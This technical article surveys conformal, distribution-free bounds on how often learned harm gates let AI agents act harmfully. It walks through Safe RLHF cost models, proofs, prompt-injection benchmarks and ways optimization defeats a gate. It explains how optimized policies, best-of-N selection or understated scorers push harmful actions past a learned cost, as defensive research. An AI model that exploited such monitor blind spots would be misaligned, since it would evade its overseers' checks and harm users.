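# Distribution-free guarantees for learned harm constraints under optimization pressure

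## Learned harm costs, constrained policies and what a guarantee would have to say

Distribution-free guarantees for learned harm constraints are statistical bounds on how often an AI system acts harmfully. "Learned" means that a trained model scores each action for harm. "Distribution-free" means that the bound holds without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. Many of these bounds come from conformal prediction and related methods, which use labelled examples to choose a threshold for the score. These methods suit a system that doesn't change, but developers keep training their systems, often to lower the same score, and each round changes the behaviour that the examples recorded.

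### The constrained problem

An AI system meets a context x, such as a user's question or the results of earlier experiments, and responds with an action a, such as a written answer or a proposed molecule. A policy, written π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each context. A language model is a policy in this sense, since it gives every possible reply some probability. Each action has a reward r(x, a), a number for how well it serves the system's purpose, and a loss ℓ(x, a), a number for harm. In the simplest case the loss is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for any other. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, write the goal as

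$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(x,a)] \le \alpha ,$$

where the symbol E stands for an average over the contexts that arise and the actions that π takes in them. The number α is the tolerance, the highest rate of harm the user accepts. With a 0-or-1 loss, α = 0.05 allows one harmful action in twenty. One of their examples is a model answering medical questions, where the reward measures helpfulness and the loss counts false claims. In another, a model proposes protein sequences and the loss marks those that cells cannot express.

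A violation rate is the probability that a deployed policy does something harmful, and it should be stated per action or per episode. An agent that takes fifty actions in an episode, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, has about a 39% chance of doing harm at least once in the episode.

Nobody has a formula for ℓ when the harm is, say, dangerous advice, so people have to judge the answers. Each judgment is a harm label, which the statistical analysis treats as the truth. Labeling is slow and expensive, so developers collect a limited number of labels, train a model on them and use the model to score everything else. The model's output is the learned cost, c(x, a), a proxy for harm.

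### How Safe RLHF learns a cost and enforces it

The standard example is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. Ordinary RLHF combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one preference, but Dai and colleagues collected separate judgments of each. Crowdworkers first marked each answer safe or unsafe, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A thorough reply to someone who wants to become a serial killer can rank above another answer for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

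The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety marks together. Let y₁ be the more harmful answer of a pair and y₂ the less harmful one, let s be +1 for an answer marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe, and let σ be the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training minimizes

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_1)-C(y_2))\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_1C(y_1))+\log\sigma(s_2C(y_2))\big].$$

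The first term pushes the cost of the more harmful answer above that of the less harmful one. It determines only the differences between costs, since adding ten to every cost leaves the term unchanged. The second term sets the zero point by pushing the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. A cost of zero then corresponds to a hypothetical answer on the border between safe and unsafe.

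Dai and colleagues started with the ideal constraint, C ≤ 0 for every answer the model might give. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to ensure that, so they limited the average cost instead, requiring E[C] + d ≤ 0, where the developer sets the constant d to make the limit stricter or looser. They enforced this limit with a Lagrange multiplier μ ≥ 0, training the policy to maximize reward minus μ times cost. (The literature usually writes the multiplier as λ, which is used for thresholds below.) After each policy update, the algorithm raises μ if the average cost is over the limit and lowers it if the average is under. They also tried seven fixed values of μ between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced reward and cost as well as updating μ during training.

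They ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. This is a large improvement, but it was measured on one set of prompts, and the method does not bound the rate on another set or after a fourth round.

Later work keeps the multiplier but applies it in new settings. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the alternating updates to models that take images as input. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model's weights unchanged and use the multiplier to choose among sampled answers. They show that the best policy's expected cost never increases as the multiplier rises, so a binary search finds the right value. Whenever the limit constrains the policy, the expected cost at that value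 equals the limit, so a well-optimized policy leaves no margin for errors in the learned cost.

### Average cost, exceedance rate and violation rate

Three numbers can all pass for "the amount of harm":

- the average learned cost, E[c(x, a)], which a Lagrange multiplier controls;
- the exceedance rate, P(c(x, a) > t), the share of actions whose learned cost is above a threshold t;
- the true violation rate, P(the action is harmful), which only harm labels reveal.

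The average cost can meet a limit even when the exceedance rate is high. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a language model under a cost limit of zero, using a method related to Safe RLHF that needs less compute. Their preferred policy met the limit with an average cost of −0.58, but the reported spread was 16.70. If the costs followed a bell curve, more than four in ten answers would have exceeded the limit. Costs of this kind can be negative, so very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, object to average-cost limits because an average can also hide rare, severe outcomes. They instead compare the new policy's whole distribution of costs with the reference policy's. This avoids relying on an average, but the costs still come from a learned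 model.

The exceedance rate and the violation rate differ because cost models make mistakes. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.83% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Suppose it were equally accurate on harmful and harmless answers, and a policy gave 20 harmful answers in 1,000. The cost model would flag about 17 of the 20 harmful answers and about 139 of the 980 harmless ones, so the exceedance rate would be near 16%, while the violation rate would be 2%.

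Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give examples of such mistakes. In one, Safe RLHF's cost model scored a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because it contained words like "dangerous" and "unethical". They attribute part of the problem to training on rankings. Five answers to a prompt give ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, so training the model to score one harmless answer higher than another can push that answer's score above zero, which marks it as unsafe. They were promoting a rival cost model and chose the examples themselves, so the examples show that these errors happen but not how often.

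Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, gives the clearest evidence of how the confusion affects a constraint. Han trained a small vision-language model with two limits of 10% each, one on harmful assistance and one on refusals of legitimate requests, and used another model's probability estimates as the costs. If those estimates were right on average, their mean would equal the rate of the event. For refusals, the mean was 0.18 but the labelled rate was 0.02, a bias of 0.16. A multiplier is updated using only the mean, so when it settles, the true rate equals the limit minus the bias. Here that would be 0.10 − 0.16 = −0.06, which no policy can reach. The multiplier on refusals therefore kept rising, although the model refused only about 2% of legitimate requests.

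A scorer that understates harm is more dangerous than one that overstates it. Han tested a second scorer, cubing each probability before applying the constraint. Cubing lowers the mean but keeps the order of the answers, so the scorer ranked them exactly as well as before. The constraint then appeared to hold, the weight on the harm penalty dropped to zero, and a separate language model judged 12.2% of answers to unseen adversarial prompts harmful. The figure was 7.5% with the original probabilities and 5.8% after a correction fitted to labelled answers. The usual tests of a harm scorer measure how well it ranks answers, so they do not show whether a limit on its average score is meaningful.

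The labels are imperfect too. Crowdworkers in the Safe RLHF study agreed with one another on safety 66.53% of the time. Any guarantee about the "true" violation rate applies only to harm as defined by a particular labelling process.

### What kind of guarantee

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a policy on part of the data and release it only if it passes a statistical test on the rest. The test limits the chance of releasing a policy whose average learned cost is too high. This bound is rigorous, but it applies to the learned cost and not to the violation rate, so it can hold while the policy causes a type of harm that the cost model overlooks. A guarantee on the violation rate has to use the labelled examples directly.

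Conformal methods use a calibration set of n labelled examples, held out from training and used only to set a threshold or choose a policy. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) presents the appeal of these methods as formal guarantees that hold at any sample size, with no assumption about the form of the data distribution or the quality of the model. The main version of the test in the previous paragraph assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. A conformal bound doesn't need this assumption. The bound also holds when the cost model is poor, but the threshold is then strict and blocks many harmless actions.

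The bound requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose ten cards with different numbers are shuffled, then nine are dealt face up and one face down. The hidden card has a one in ten chance of being the highest, because every card was equally likely to be dealt last. This holds whatever the numbers are, even if one of them is a million. If the threshold is the highest visible number, the hidden card will exceed it in one deal out of ten. With n visible cards the chance is 1/(n + 1). Conformal methods build on this counting argument.

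Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data need not be independent. In the card game, anyone who knows the deck can work out the hidden card from the other nine. *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) gives another example, which amounts to tossing a coin of unknown bias. Each toss carries information about the next, but their order makes no difference. Exchangeability fails if a player swaps the hidden card for one of their own choosing. The one-in-ten figure then no longer applies, even though the nine visible cards haven't changed.

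Guarantees also differ in what they average over. Let λ̂ be the threshold computed from a calibration set, and let R(λ̂) be the resulting violation rate.

A guarantee in expectation, E[R(λ̂)] ≤ α, bounds the average of R(λ̂) over random draws of the calibration set. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves such a bound for a rule that compares the average loss on the calibration set, plus a small correction, with α. A high-probability guarantee, P(R(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ, keeps the violation rate within the tolerance α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the general method for obtaining it.

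A guarantee in expectation does not imply a high-probability guarantee, nor the reverse. Suppose α is 5%, and half of all calibration sets lead to a violation rate of 3% and half to 7%. The average is 5%, so the guarantee in expectation holds even though half of the calibration sets lead to a rate above the tolerance. A high-probability guarantee with δ = 10% rules this out, because it allows at most 10% of calibration sets to lead to a rate above 5%. But it does not limit the violation rate for those 10%, and if that rate were 100%, the overall average could reach 14.5%. A developer who calibrates once and then runs the system for a year depends on a single calibration set, and will usually care more about the high-probability guarantee.

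That version requires stronger assumptions about the data. Bates and colleagues assume independent examples from one distribution, and *Learn then Bet* (2026) notes that exchangeability alone is not enough in general. The card example shows why. The nine visible cards determine the hidden one, so in any given deal the threshold is certain either to hold or to fail. The one-in-ten figure is true only as an average over deals.

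### The question

Suppose a developer has a reference policy, π₀, whose behaviour supplied the calibration set. A gate executes an action proposed by the policy if the action's learned cost is at most λ, and otherwise stops. The developer has calibrated λ properly, so the violation rate of π₀ behind the gate is at most α, in one of the two senses above. The developer then trains a new policy, π, for high reward and low learned cost, using the same cost model as the gate.

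The contexts, the cost model and the threshold are the same as before, but the actions have changed in a direction that depends on the cost. In the earlier analysis of price-based selection, the ideal new policy π multiplies π₀'s probability for each action by a factor that grows with the reward and shrinks with the learned cost. It therefore favours actions with low learned costs, including harmful ones whose cost the model underestimates. The calibration examples came from π₀, so they don't represent the actions that π chooses. If a threshold is valid for the reference policy, what still holds for a policy optimized against the same cost?

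## Setting a stopping threshold for an agent that does not change

This section starts with the reference policy π₀, which stays fixed behind its gate. The proof that bounds its violation rate is a few lines long and uses each assumption at one step.

### The rule

The developer first records n episodes of the reference policy without a gate. People, or a fixed automatic rule, then mark the first harmful action in each episode, if there is one. A gate with threshold λ would have ended each episode at the first action with a learned cost above λ. The loss Lᵢ(λ) is 1 if episode i would have included a harmful action by that point and 0 if not, so the violation rate here counts episodes, not actions.

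The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues, conformal risk control, picks the most permissive threshold that passes a slightly strict test on these losses:

$$\hat\lambda=\max\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

Without the two added 1s, the fraction would be the ordinary harm rate on the calibration set. The 1s stand for the new episode, which the formula counts as harmful in advance. This version follows *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026), which calibrates gates for language models that use tools. In that paper a larger λ is more cautious, so the method takes the smallest passing value.

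A developer can find λ̂ by sorting. If the first harmful action in an episode is its seventh, the gate lets that action through only if all seven costs so far are at most λ. The highest of the seven is the episode's critical cost, and the episode counts as a loss exactly when λ is at or above it. If the formula allows k losses, the developer lists the critical costs of the harmful episodes from lowest to highest and sets λ̂ just below the (k + 1)th. Harmless episodes affect λ̂ only by adding to n.

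### Why the bound holds

The claim is that the expected loss on a new episode is at most α. The proof compares λ̂ with a threshold that nobody can compute in practice, because it also uses the new episode, number n + 1:

$$\lambda^{*}=\max\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}L_i(\lambda)\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

1. Boundedness: the new loss is at most 1, so the sum of all n + 1 losses is at most 1 plus the sum of the first n. Every threshold that passes the test for λ̂ therefore passes the test for λ*, which means λ̂ ≤ λ*.
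2. Monotonicity: raising λ can only lengthen the part of an episode that the gate allows, and harm already done stays on the record. The loss therefore never falls as λ rises, and the new episode's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ*.
3. Exchangeability: λ* depends on the n + 1 episodes only as an unordered collection. Given that collection, the new episode is equally likely to be any member of it, so its expected loss at λ* is the average of all n + 1 losses there. By the definition of λ*, that average is at most α.

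Together these steps give

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\lambda^{*})]\ \le\ \alpha .$$

At least one threshold must also pass the test for the argument to hold. A threshold that stops every action has zero loss on every episode, so it passes whenever α is at least 1/(n + 1).

Monotonicity is the easiest of the three to overlook. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate for agents that operate a phone. Its proof goes straight from the average of the n + 1 losses at λ̂ to the expected loss of the new example. That step isn't valid, because λ̂ is computed from the first n examples alone, so the new example's loss at λ̂ can't be treated like the others. The conclusion still holds, because the loss is monotone and the comparison with λ* repairs the gap. That repair doesn't work for a loss that can fall as λ rises, which becomes a problem when calibration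 has to choose between whole policies.

The proof requires episodes to be exchangeable, but the actions within an episode need not be independent. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives the example of conversations in which people try to talk a chatbot into unsafe answers. Suppose each conversation begins by drawing an attacker at random from a fixed pool, and the attacker may change tactics at every turn in response to the replies. The conversations are then exchangeable even though the turns within them are not. A developer could collect a calibration set of such conversations by hiring randomly chosen teams of testers.

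The rule also keeps the expected loss close to the tolerance α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the examples are independent and the scores are continuous enough, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1).

### What 492 episodes can certify

Yu and colleagues calibrate on 492 episodes, so the gate may let through at most k harmful calibration episodes, where k is the largest whole number with (1 + k)/493 ≤ α.

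| Tolerance α | 493 × α | Harmful episodes allowed | Share of the 492 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49.3 | 48 | 9.8% |
| 5% | 24.65 | 23 | 4.7% |
| 1% | 4.93 | 3 | 0.6% |
| 0.2% | 0.986 | no threshold passes | – |

The correction uses up little of the tolerance at 10% but a large part of it at 1%. If the tolerance is below 1/493, or about 0.203%, even a calibration set with no harmful episodes isn't enough, because the added 1 alone exceeds the limit. The developer can still stop every action, which is safe without any data. Certifying a rate of one harmful episode in 1,000 requires at least 999 labelled episodes, and certifying one in a million requires at least 999,999. For severe harms, where the acceptable rate is tiny, this minimum can rule out the method however good the learned cost is.

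The bound holds in expectation, so a single calibration set can lead to a higher rate. In an experiment on finding tumours in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images and a tolerance of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the losses followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of the spread comes from the limited number of test images. A high-probability guarantee needs a different rule, such as Learn then Test, which treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test.

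The bound applies to the violation rate, which is the probability, over all episodes, that a new episode is harmful and the gate lets the harm happen. It doesn't limit the share of harmful episodes among those that the gate lets finish. If a gate stops 90% of episodes before any harm, a 5% bound still allows half of the remaining episodes to be harmful.

### A poor learned cost makes the gate stop more often

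The bound holds however poor the learned cost is, as long as the developer sets the cost before calibration and doesn't change it afterwards. As Zhang and colleagues point out, even a gate that always halts the agent immediately meets any tolerance, so the quality of the cost affects only how much useful work the gate allows.

Yu and colleagues calculate how often a gate must stop harmless episodes that it can't distinguish from harmful ones. Suppose a harmful episode and a harmless one produce the same costs up to the decisive action. The gate must then stop both with the same probability. If a share p of such episodes is harmful, keeping the violation rate at α requires stopping the harmless ones with probability at least 1 − α/p. One of their agents has a harm rate of 22.5% without a gate. With that rate as p and α = 5%, the gate must stop at least about 78% of the harmless episodes.

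Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, tested the gate on tool calls, the structured commands through which an agent sends an email or makes a payment. They compared two scores for detecting arguments that an attacker had planted, such as a false recipient. One ranked a planted argument above a genuine one 93% of the time, partly because it used knowledge of the attack that a real system wouldn't have. The other did so 71% of the time. With a tolerance of 2%, the gate let through planted targets at a rate of at most 0.3% in all six language models they tested, whichever score it used. They then removed the attacker's exact wording from the text used to compute the score, which made its ranking worse than chance. After recalibration, the gate still let through planted targets at a rate of only 0.04%, but it blocked or changed 84% of the harmless arguments.

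A learned harm score can also fail by being too coarse. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) studied email filters and bounded false alarms instead of harm, but the counting is the same. When asked how likely an email was to be malicious, OpenAI's GPT-4o returned only ten different scores, so there were few places to put a threshold. To keep the false-alarm rate within 1%, the rule had to use a threshold that gave 0.1%, and the filter caught only 56.4% of the unwanted emails. Averaging three varied answers for each email produced 105 different scores, and the filter then caught 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%. A threshold tuned on validation data in the usual way caught more in both cases but exceeded the 1% limit.

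### Calibrating on whole episodes

An agent that uses tools can do harm through a series of actions that each look harmless. In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent reads a private certificate, copies a field from it into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organization. The email is a leak only because of what the agent read earlier. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that each step depends on the ones before it, so a run may not be well calibrated even if its individual steps are.

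Checking only the end of the run is no better. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies the formula above to complete runs of agents that look up documents and call tools, and compares this with calibrating on a score for the final answer. In a test built from a public question-answering dataset, Opoku and Banahene made it harder for the agent to find the right passage and set a tolerance of 8%. The gate that used only the final answer accepted failed runs at a rate of 31.7%, since a fluent answer can rest on the wrong passage. The gates that scored the whole run let through almost no failures, but intervened in about 68% of runs. Neither kind of gate had a guarantee in this test, because the test data differed from the calibration data, so the comparison shows only that the score must include the earlier steps if the harm can arise there.

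Yu and colleagues report the most thorough test of episode-level calibration on language-model agents. Their method, CARB (Conformal Agent Risk Budget), keeps a ledger of harm for each episode, with five categories: leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions and security events. An entry stays in the ledger even if the agent later repairs the damage, so the loss is monotone. A system that gave credit for repairs would need a different loss.

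They tested CARB on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out an ordinary task while the tool responses may contain instructions planted by an attacker. They recorded 984 episodes without a gate from each of two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The ledger marked about 13% of the first model's episodes and 22.5% of the second's as harmful. They split the 984 episodes at random into 492 for calibration and 492 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. The score in this experiment was a sum of hand-set weights rather than the output of a trained model. For example, sending something outside the organization added 0.25, and a visible path from private data to the outgoing action added 0.52. The bound still applies because the theorem covers any fixed score.

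The paper's second method, G-CARB, changes only the information used to compute the cost. It builds a graph that links earlier records to later actions through shared identifiers or copied text. When the agent proposes to send something out, G-CARB computes the cost using only the records on a path from a private source to that action. The ledger still covers every action the agent has taken. With Qwen2.5 and a tolerance of 5%, G-CARB used less than half of the records. Compared with a version that used the full history, the share of episodes it stopped was 16 percentage points lower, and the share in which the agent finished its task without help was 10 percentage points higher.

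Choosing records at random worked about as well as choosing them with the graph, so the graph was not the reason for G-CARB's fewer needless stops. Yu and colleagues tested a version that kept the proposed action and as many earlier records as G-CARB would have kept, but chose those records at random. At a 5% tolerance, its violation rate matched G-CARB's to three decimal places for both models, and the share of episodes it stopped differed by at most 0.3 percentage points. The hand-set weights probably explain this. Private or planted text anywhere in the selected records raises the cost, even if it is unrelated to the proposed action, so dropping records of any kind lowers the cost and prevents needless stops.

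The graph did help in cases that Yu and colleagues constructed to need it. One set had 80 leaks and 240 near misses, such as a private file that the agent reads but never sends. Every gate blocked all the leaks. G-CARB blocked none of the near misses, while the full-history version blocked a third of them and the random version two thirds. These results confirm that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't show how often such cases occur in real work.

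In all the AgentDojo tests of CARB, the average violation rate stayed below the tolerance. The theorem guarantees this result because the tests split a fixed set of episodes at random into two halves, which makes the episodes exchangeable by construction. The tests give no evidence that next month's episodes will resemble the recorded ones, and nobody has checked the ledger against human judgments of harm. The tests do measure how much work the gate prevents. Qwen2.5 finished 43.6% of its tasks without a gate and 16.8% with a 5% tolerance and the random selection of records. Qwen3 was harmful more often and finished almost nothing at that tolerance, because the gate stopped 99% of its episodes.

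### Harm per step and harm per episode

CORA, the gate for phone agents, uses the same formula but counts single steps. The agent looks at the screen and proposes to tap, type or swipe. A trained model that Feng and colleagues call the Guardian scores the risk of that action on that screen, given the user's goal. If the score is at most λ, the phone executes the action. Otherwise, a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user for confirmation or have the agent reconsider. The system keeps the user's original goal fixed and treats text on the screen as untrusted, so that a pop-up message can't redirect the agent.

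On 1,075 steps with a tolerance of 5%, calibration set the threshold at 0.952. The agent executed 89.95% of the proposed steps, and 2.42% of steps were both harmful and executed, about half the tolerance. The theory predicts a rate closer to the tolerance when scores are continuous and the calibration and test data match, so either many steps shared the same high scores or the calibration and test steps differed. When Feng and colleagues let text on the screen influence the goal, the Guardian's scores became less reliable. Calibration lowered the threshold to 0.378, and the rate of executed harm was 4.19%, within the tolerance.

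In a separate test of the Diagnostician with the same threshold of 0.952, the agent executed a harmful action at 5.67% of steps, above the tolerance. The share of steps it executed also rose, from 89.95% to 93.30%. This would happen if the Diagnostician sent some blocked actions back for execution. The calibrated loss counts only actions that the Guardian passes, so the bound does not cover harm from blocked actions that are later executed.

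Feng and colleagues also tested CORA on 150 harmful phone tasks that they wrote separately from the calibration data. With CORA, the agent executed 80% of the steps, and executed harm occurred in 4.37% of all steps. Without CORA, it executed only 44% of the steps, and the harm rate was lower, at 3.58% of all steps. (They call the share of steps executed the "Goal Achievement Rate", but it doesn't measure whether the agent completed the task.) As a share of executed steps, harm was 5.34% with CORA and 6.42% without it. CORA's main benefit was therefore that the agent executed more steps, with a modest reduction in the share of those steps that were harmful.

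Users care about the risk of a whole task, which a per-step bound constrains only loosely. Opoku and Banahene show that a task's risk lies between the risk of its riskiest step and the sum of the risks of all its steps. For a task of 20 steps, each with a 2.42% risk, the chance of at least one harmful action is anywhere from 2.4% to 48%. It is near the bottom of this range if the harmful steps are concentrated in the same few tasks, and near the top if they are spread across many.

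Yu and colleagues prove that the step rate can be low no matter how many episodes end in harm. Suppose each episode has 20 actions, only the last can be harmful, and it is harmful in 30% of episodes. A harmful episode then has one harmful action in 20, a step rate of 5%, and the others have a step rate of zero. A gate that never stops anything keeps every episode within a 5% limit on the step rate, yet 30% of episodes end in harm. In longer episodes, the extra harmless actions lower the step rate further.

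They found the same pattern in the AgentDojo recordings. For comparison with CARB, they built their own gate, which is not a copy of CORA. It limits the step rate, which is 1 divided by the number of executed actions if the episode is harmful and 0 otherwise. The table shows the gate's results next to those of CARB with the random selection of records.

| Model | Tolerance | Step-based gate: harmful-step rate | Step-based gate: harmful episodes | CARB: harmful episodes | CARB: episodes stopped |
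|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 53.5% |

The step-based gate met its own target every time, but in three of the four rows it left as many harmful episodes as having no gate. The comparison is not fully controlled, because the step-based gate also computed its cost from the proposed action alone, without any history. But the low step rates in the third column and the high episode rates in the fourth come from the same runs of the same gate, so the gap between them comes only from counting harm by step rather than by episode.

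### What an overall average hides

Averages can also hide harm within a single action. A tool call to pay an invoice has several arguments, including an amount, a message and an account number. Text from an untrusted email may reasonably influence the message, but it should never set the account number. Rahman and colleagues therefore give each argument a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and ask what a bound on the average over all arguments implies for one role.

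How high the violation rate can be within a role depends on how common the role is. If role r makes up a fraction p_r of all arguments and the overall violation rate is at most α, the rate within that role can be as high as α/p_r, which happens when all the violations fall in that role. Targets made up about 12% of the arguments in their data, so an overall limit of 1% allows a violation rate of about 8% among targets. This concentration also occurred in practice on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions, where a gate with an overall tolerance of 10% had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every target that an attacker had changed.

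To fix this, Rahman and colleagues apply the formula separately to each role, with its own threshold, tolerance and calibration set of n_r arguments. Each role then has its own floor of 1/(n_r + 1). Targets were common enough for this, with between 145 and 531 calibration examples per model and floors between 0.2% and 0.7%. For credentials, such as passwords, no model had more than 22 examples in a calibration set, and the average floor ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% depending on the model. Even all six models together had only about 91 examples, and a tolerance of 1% requires at least 99. Rahman and colleagues therefore had to pool credentials with targets and commands. The bound for the pooled group is valid, but it covers an average over the group, in which credentials are again rare. The most dangerous arguments can thus be the hardest to certify, because agents seldom use them.

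Separate thresholds also reduce task completion more than a single threshold does. Across the six models, a dangerous argument got through in 39.7% of attacked episodes with no defence, 6.0% with one overall threshold and none with a threshold per role. Task completion was 35.1% with no defence, 27.4% with the overall threshold and 9.9% with separate thresholds, though the last figure rose to 25.2% when the gate replaced a suspicious argument with a trusted value instead of rejecting the call. The overall threshold had a tolerance of 10% and the separate ones 1% or 2%, so some of the difference in both safety and task completion comes from the stricter limits rather than from separating the roles.

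The mix of attacks and ordinary use matters in the same way. If only 1% of conversations are attacks, a system with no gate meets a 5% tolerance on all conversations, even if every attack succeeds. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by calibrating only on attacks, so their bound limits the share of attacks that succeed, however rare attacks are. Rahman and colleagues include harmless arguments in their main rate, but attackers had targeted between 85% and 94% of the relevant arguments in their benchmarks, so the rate is close to the success rate of the attacks. The same rate would be much less informative in a deployment where attacks are rare.

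### Recorded episodes and live ones

All these calibrations replay recordings. The developer takes an episode that ran without a gate, cuts it where the gate would have stopped it, and counts the harm up to the cut. Yu and colleagues prove that this gives the same result as running the gate live, provided the gate does not affect the agent before it stops the episode. Until then, the agent receives the same inputs and, with the same random draws, takes the same actions. They also ran the gate live on 64 episodes, and its scores and decisions matched a recalculation on all 135 proposed actions. This shows that the software works as intended, but the sample is too small and selective to estimate a violation rate.

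The condition rules out many gates that people would want to use. If a gate warns the agent, edits its instructions or asks it to try again, the agent may then do things that appear in no recording. CORA's Diagnostician, for example, tells the agent to reconsider and lets the task continue. From then on, the agent's proposals depend on the intervention, while the calibration steps came from agents running without one. Replacing suspicious arguments in tool calls raises the same problem, and Rahman and colleagues estimated its benefit from fixed recordings, without letting the agent respond to the change. To calibrate such a gate properly, a developer has to collect episodes with the interventions switched on. Even then, changing the threshold changes when the interventions occur, so recordings made at one threshold don't show what the agent would do at another.

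## How optimization breaks the guarantee

The developer now replaces the reference policy π₀ with the optimized policy π and keeps the old threshold. The loss remains bounded and monotone, so two of the three steps in the proof still hold. The exchangeability step fails because the n calibration episodes came from π₀ and the new episode comes from π.

The developer no longer has a proof that the old threshold is safe. It may still be safe, because exchangeability is sufficient but not necessary for the bound to hold, and a more careful new policy will do less harm under the same threshold. But four causes can push the violation rate above the tolerance.

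### Four causes

The simplest reason the guarantee breaks is that the new policy proposes different actions. Suppose a medical assistant recommends a drug dose in 10% of its replies and otherwise refers the user to a doctor. With the gate in place, 10% of the dose recommendations are harmful and none of the referrals are, so the violation rate per reply is 1%. Training for helpfulness raises the share of dose recommendations to 50%. The violation rate rises to 5%, even though the learned cost is as accurate as before on each kind of reply and the new policy words its recommendations the same way.

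Selection can also favour actions whose harm the learned cost underestimates. Suppose an agent drafts ten replies to a request, all harmful and each with a true cost of 0.5. The cost model's estimates are right on average but spread evenly and independently between 0.4 and 0.6. A gate with λ = 0.45 lets through a quarter of such drafts. With the same drafts and cost model, a harmful reply gets through 94% of the time if the agent submits only the draft with the lowest estimate, because the gate then stops the agent only when all ten estimates are above 0.45.

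A third cause is that the policy, or the choice of policy, depends on the calibration data. Suppose a developer tolerates harm in at most 5% of actions and has twenty candidate policies, each harmful in 8% of its actions. The developer labels 100 actions from each and accepts a candidate if at most four are harmful, which is what the conformal formula allows. Each candidate has about a 9% chance of passing by luck, but the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is about 85%. Prinster and colleagues describe the same bias when a developer uses old data to estimate every candidate's risk and then deploys the most aggressively optimized one that looks safe. Candidates whose risk is underestimated are more likely to pass.

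Zhou and Wang (2026) measured this bias for thresholds in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*. They studied classifiers that answer only when a risk score is low enough. They chose the most permissive threshold whose observed error rate on 200 calibration examples was at most 5%, without correcting for the search over many thresholds. On new data from the same distribution, the error rate among accepted inputs exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

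The dependence builds up when a system learns in rounds. For example, a protein-design model proposes sequences, a laboratory tests them, and the results train the next version of the model. The distribution of the next proposals then depends on all the earlier results, which statisticians call feedback covariate shift. A guarantee for any policy fixed in advance doesn't cover a policy chosen using the same data.

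Finally, the environment can react to the policy. Suppose an email agent rarely opens links, and 1% of the links it opens are malicious. A new policy opens every link, attackers notice and send more malicious ones, and soon 10% are malicious. The same action is now ten times as likely to do harm, and comparing the two policies' action probabilities can't reveal this change. Prinster and colleagues rule out such changes by assuming a stationary environment, and other methods limit each policy update so that the reaction stays small.

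### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to optimize a policy. The system draws N actions from the reference policy, scores them and executes the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, so all of the optimization pressure comes from N.

Suppose that 1% of the reference policy's gate-passing actions are harmful, and that these actions score best on the objective. They might be confident false claims in a system that maximizes user approval. The system draws N actions that have all passed the gate. If even one of them is harmful, it wins, so the result is harmless only when all N are harmless:

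$$P(\text{harm}) = 1-0.99^{N}.$$

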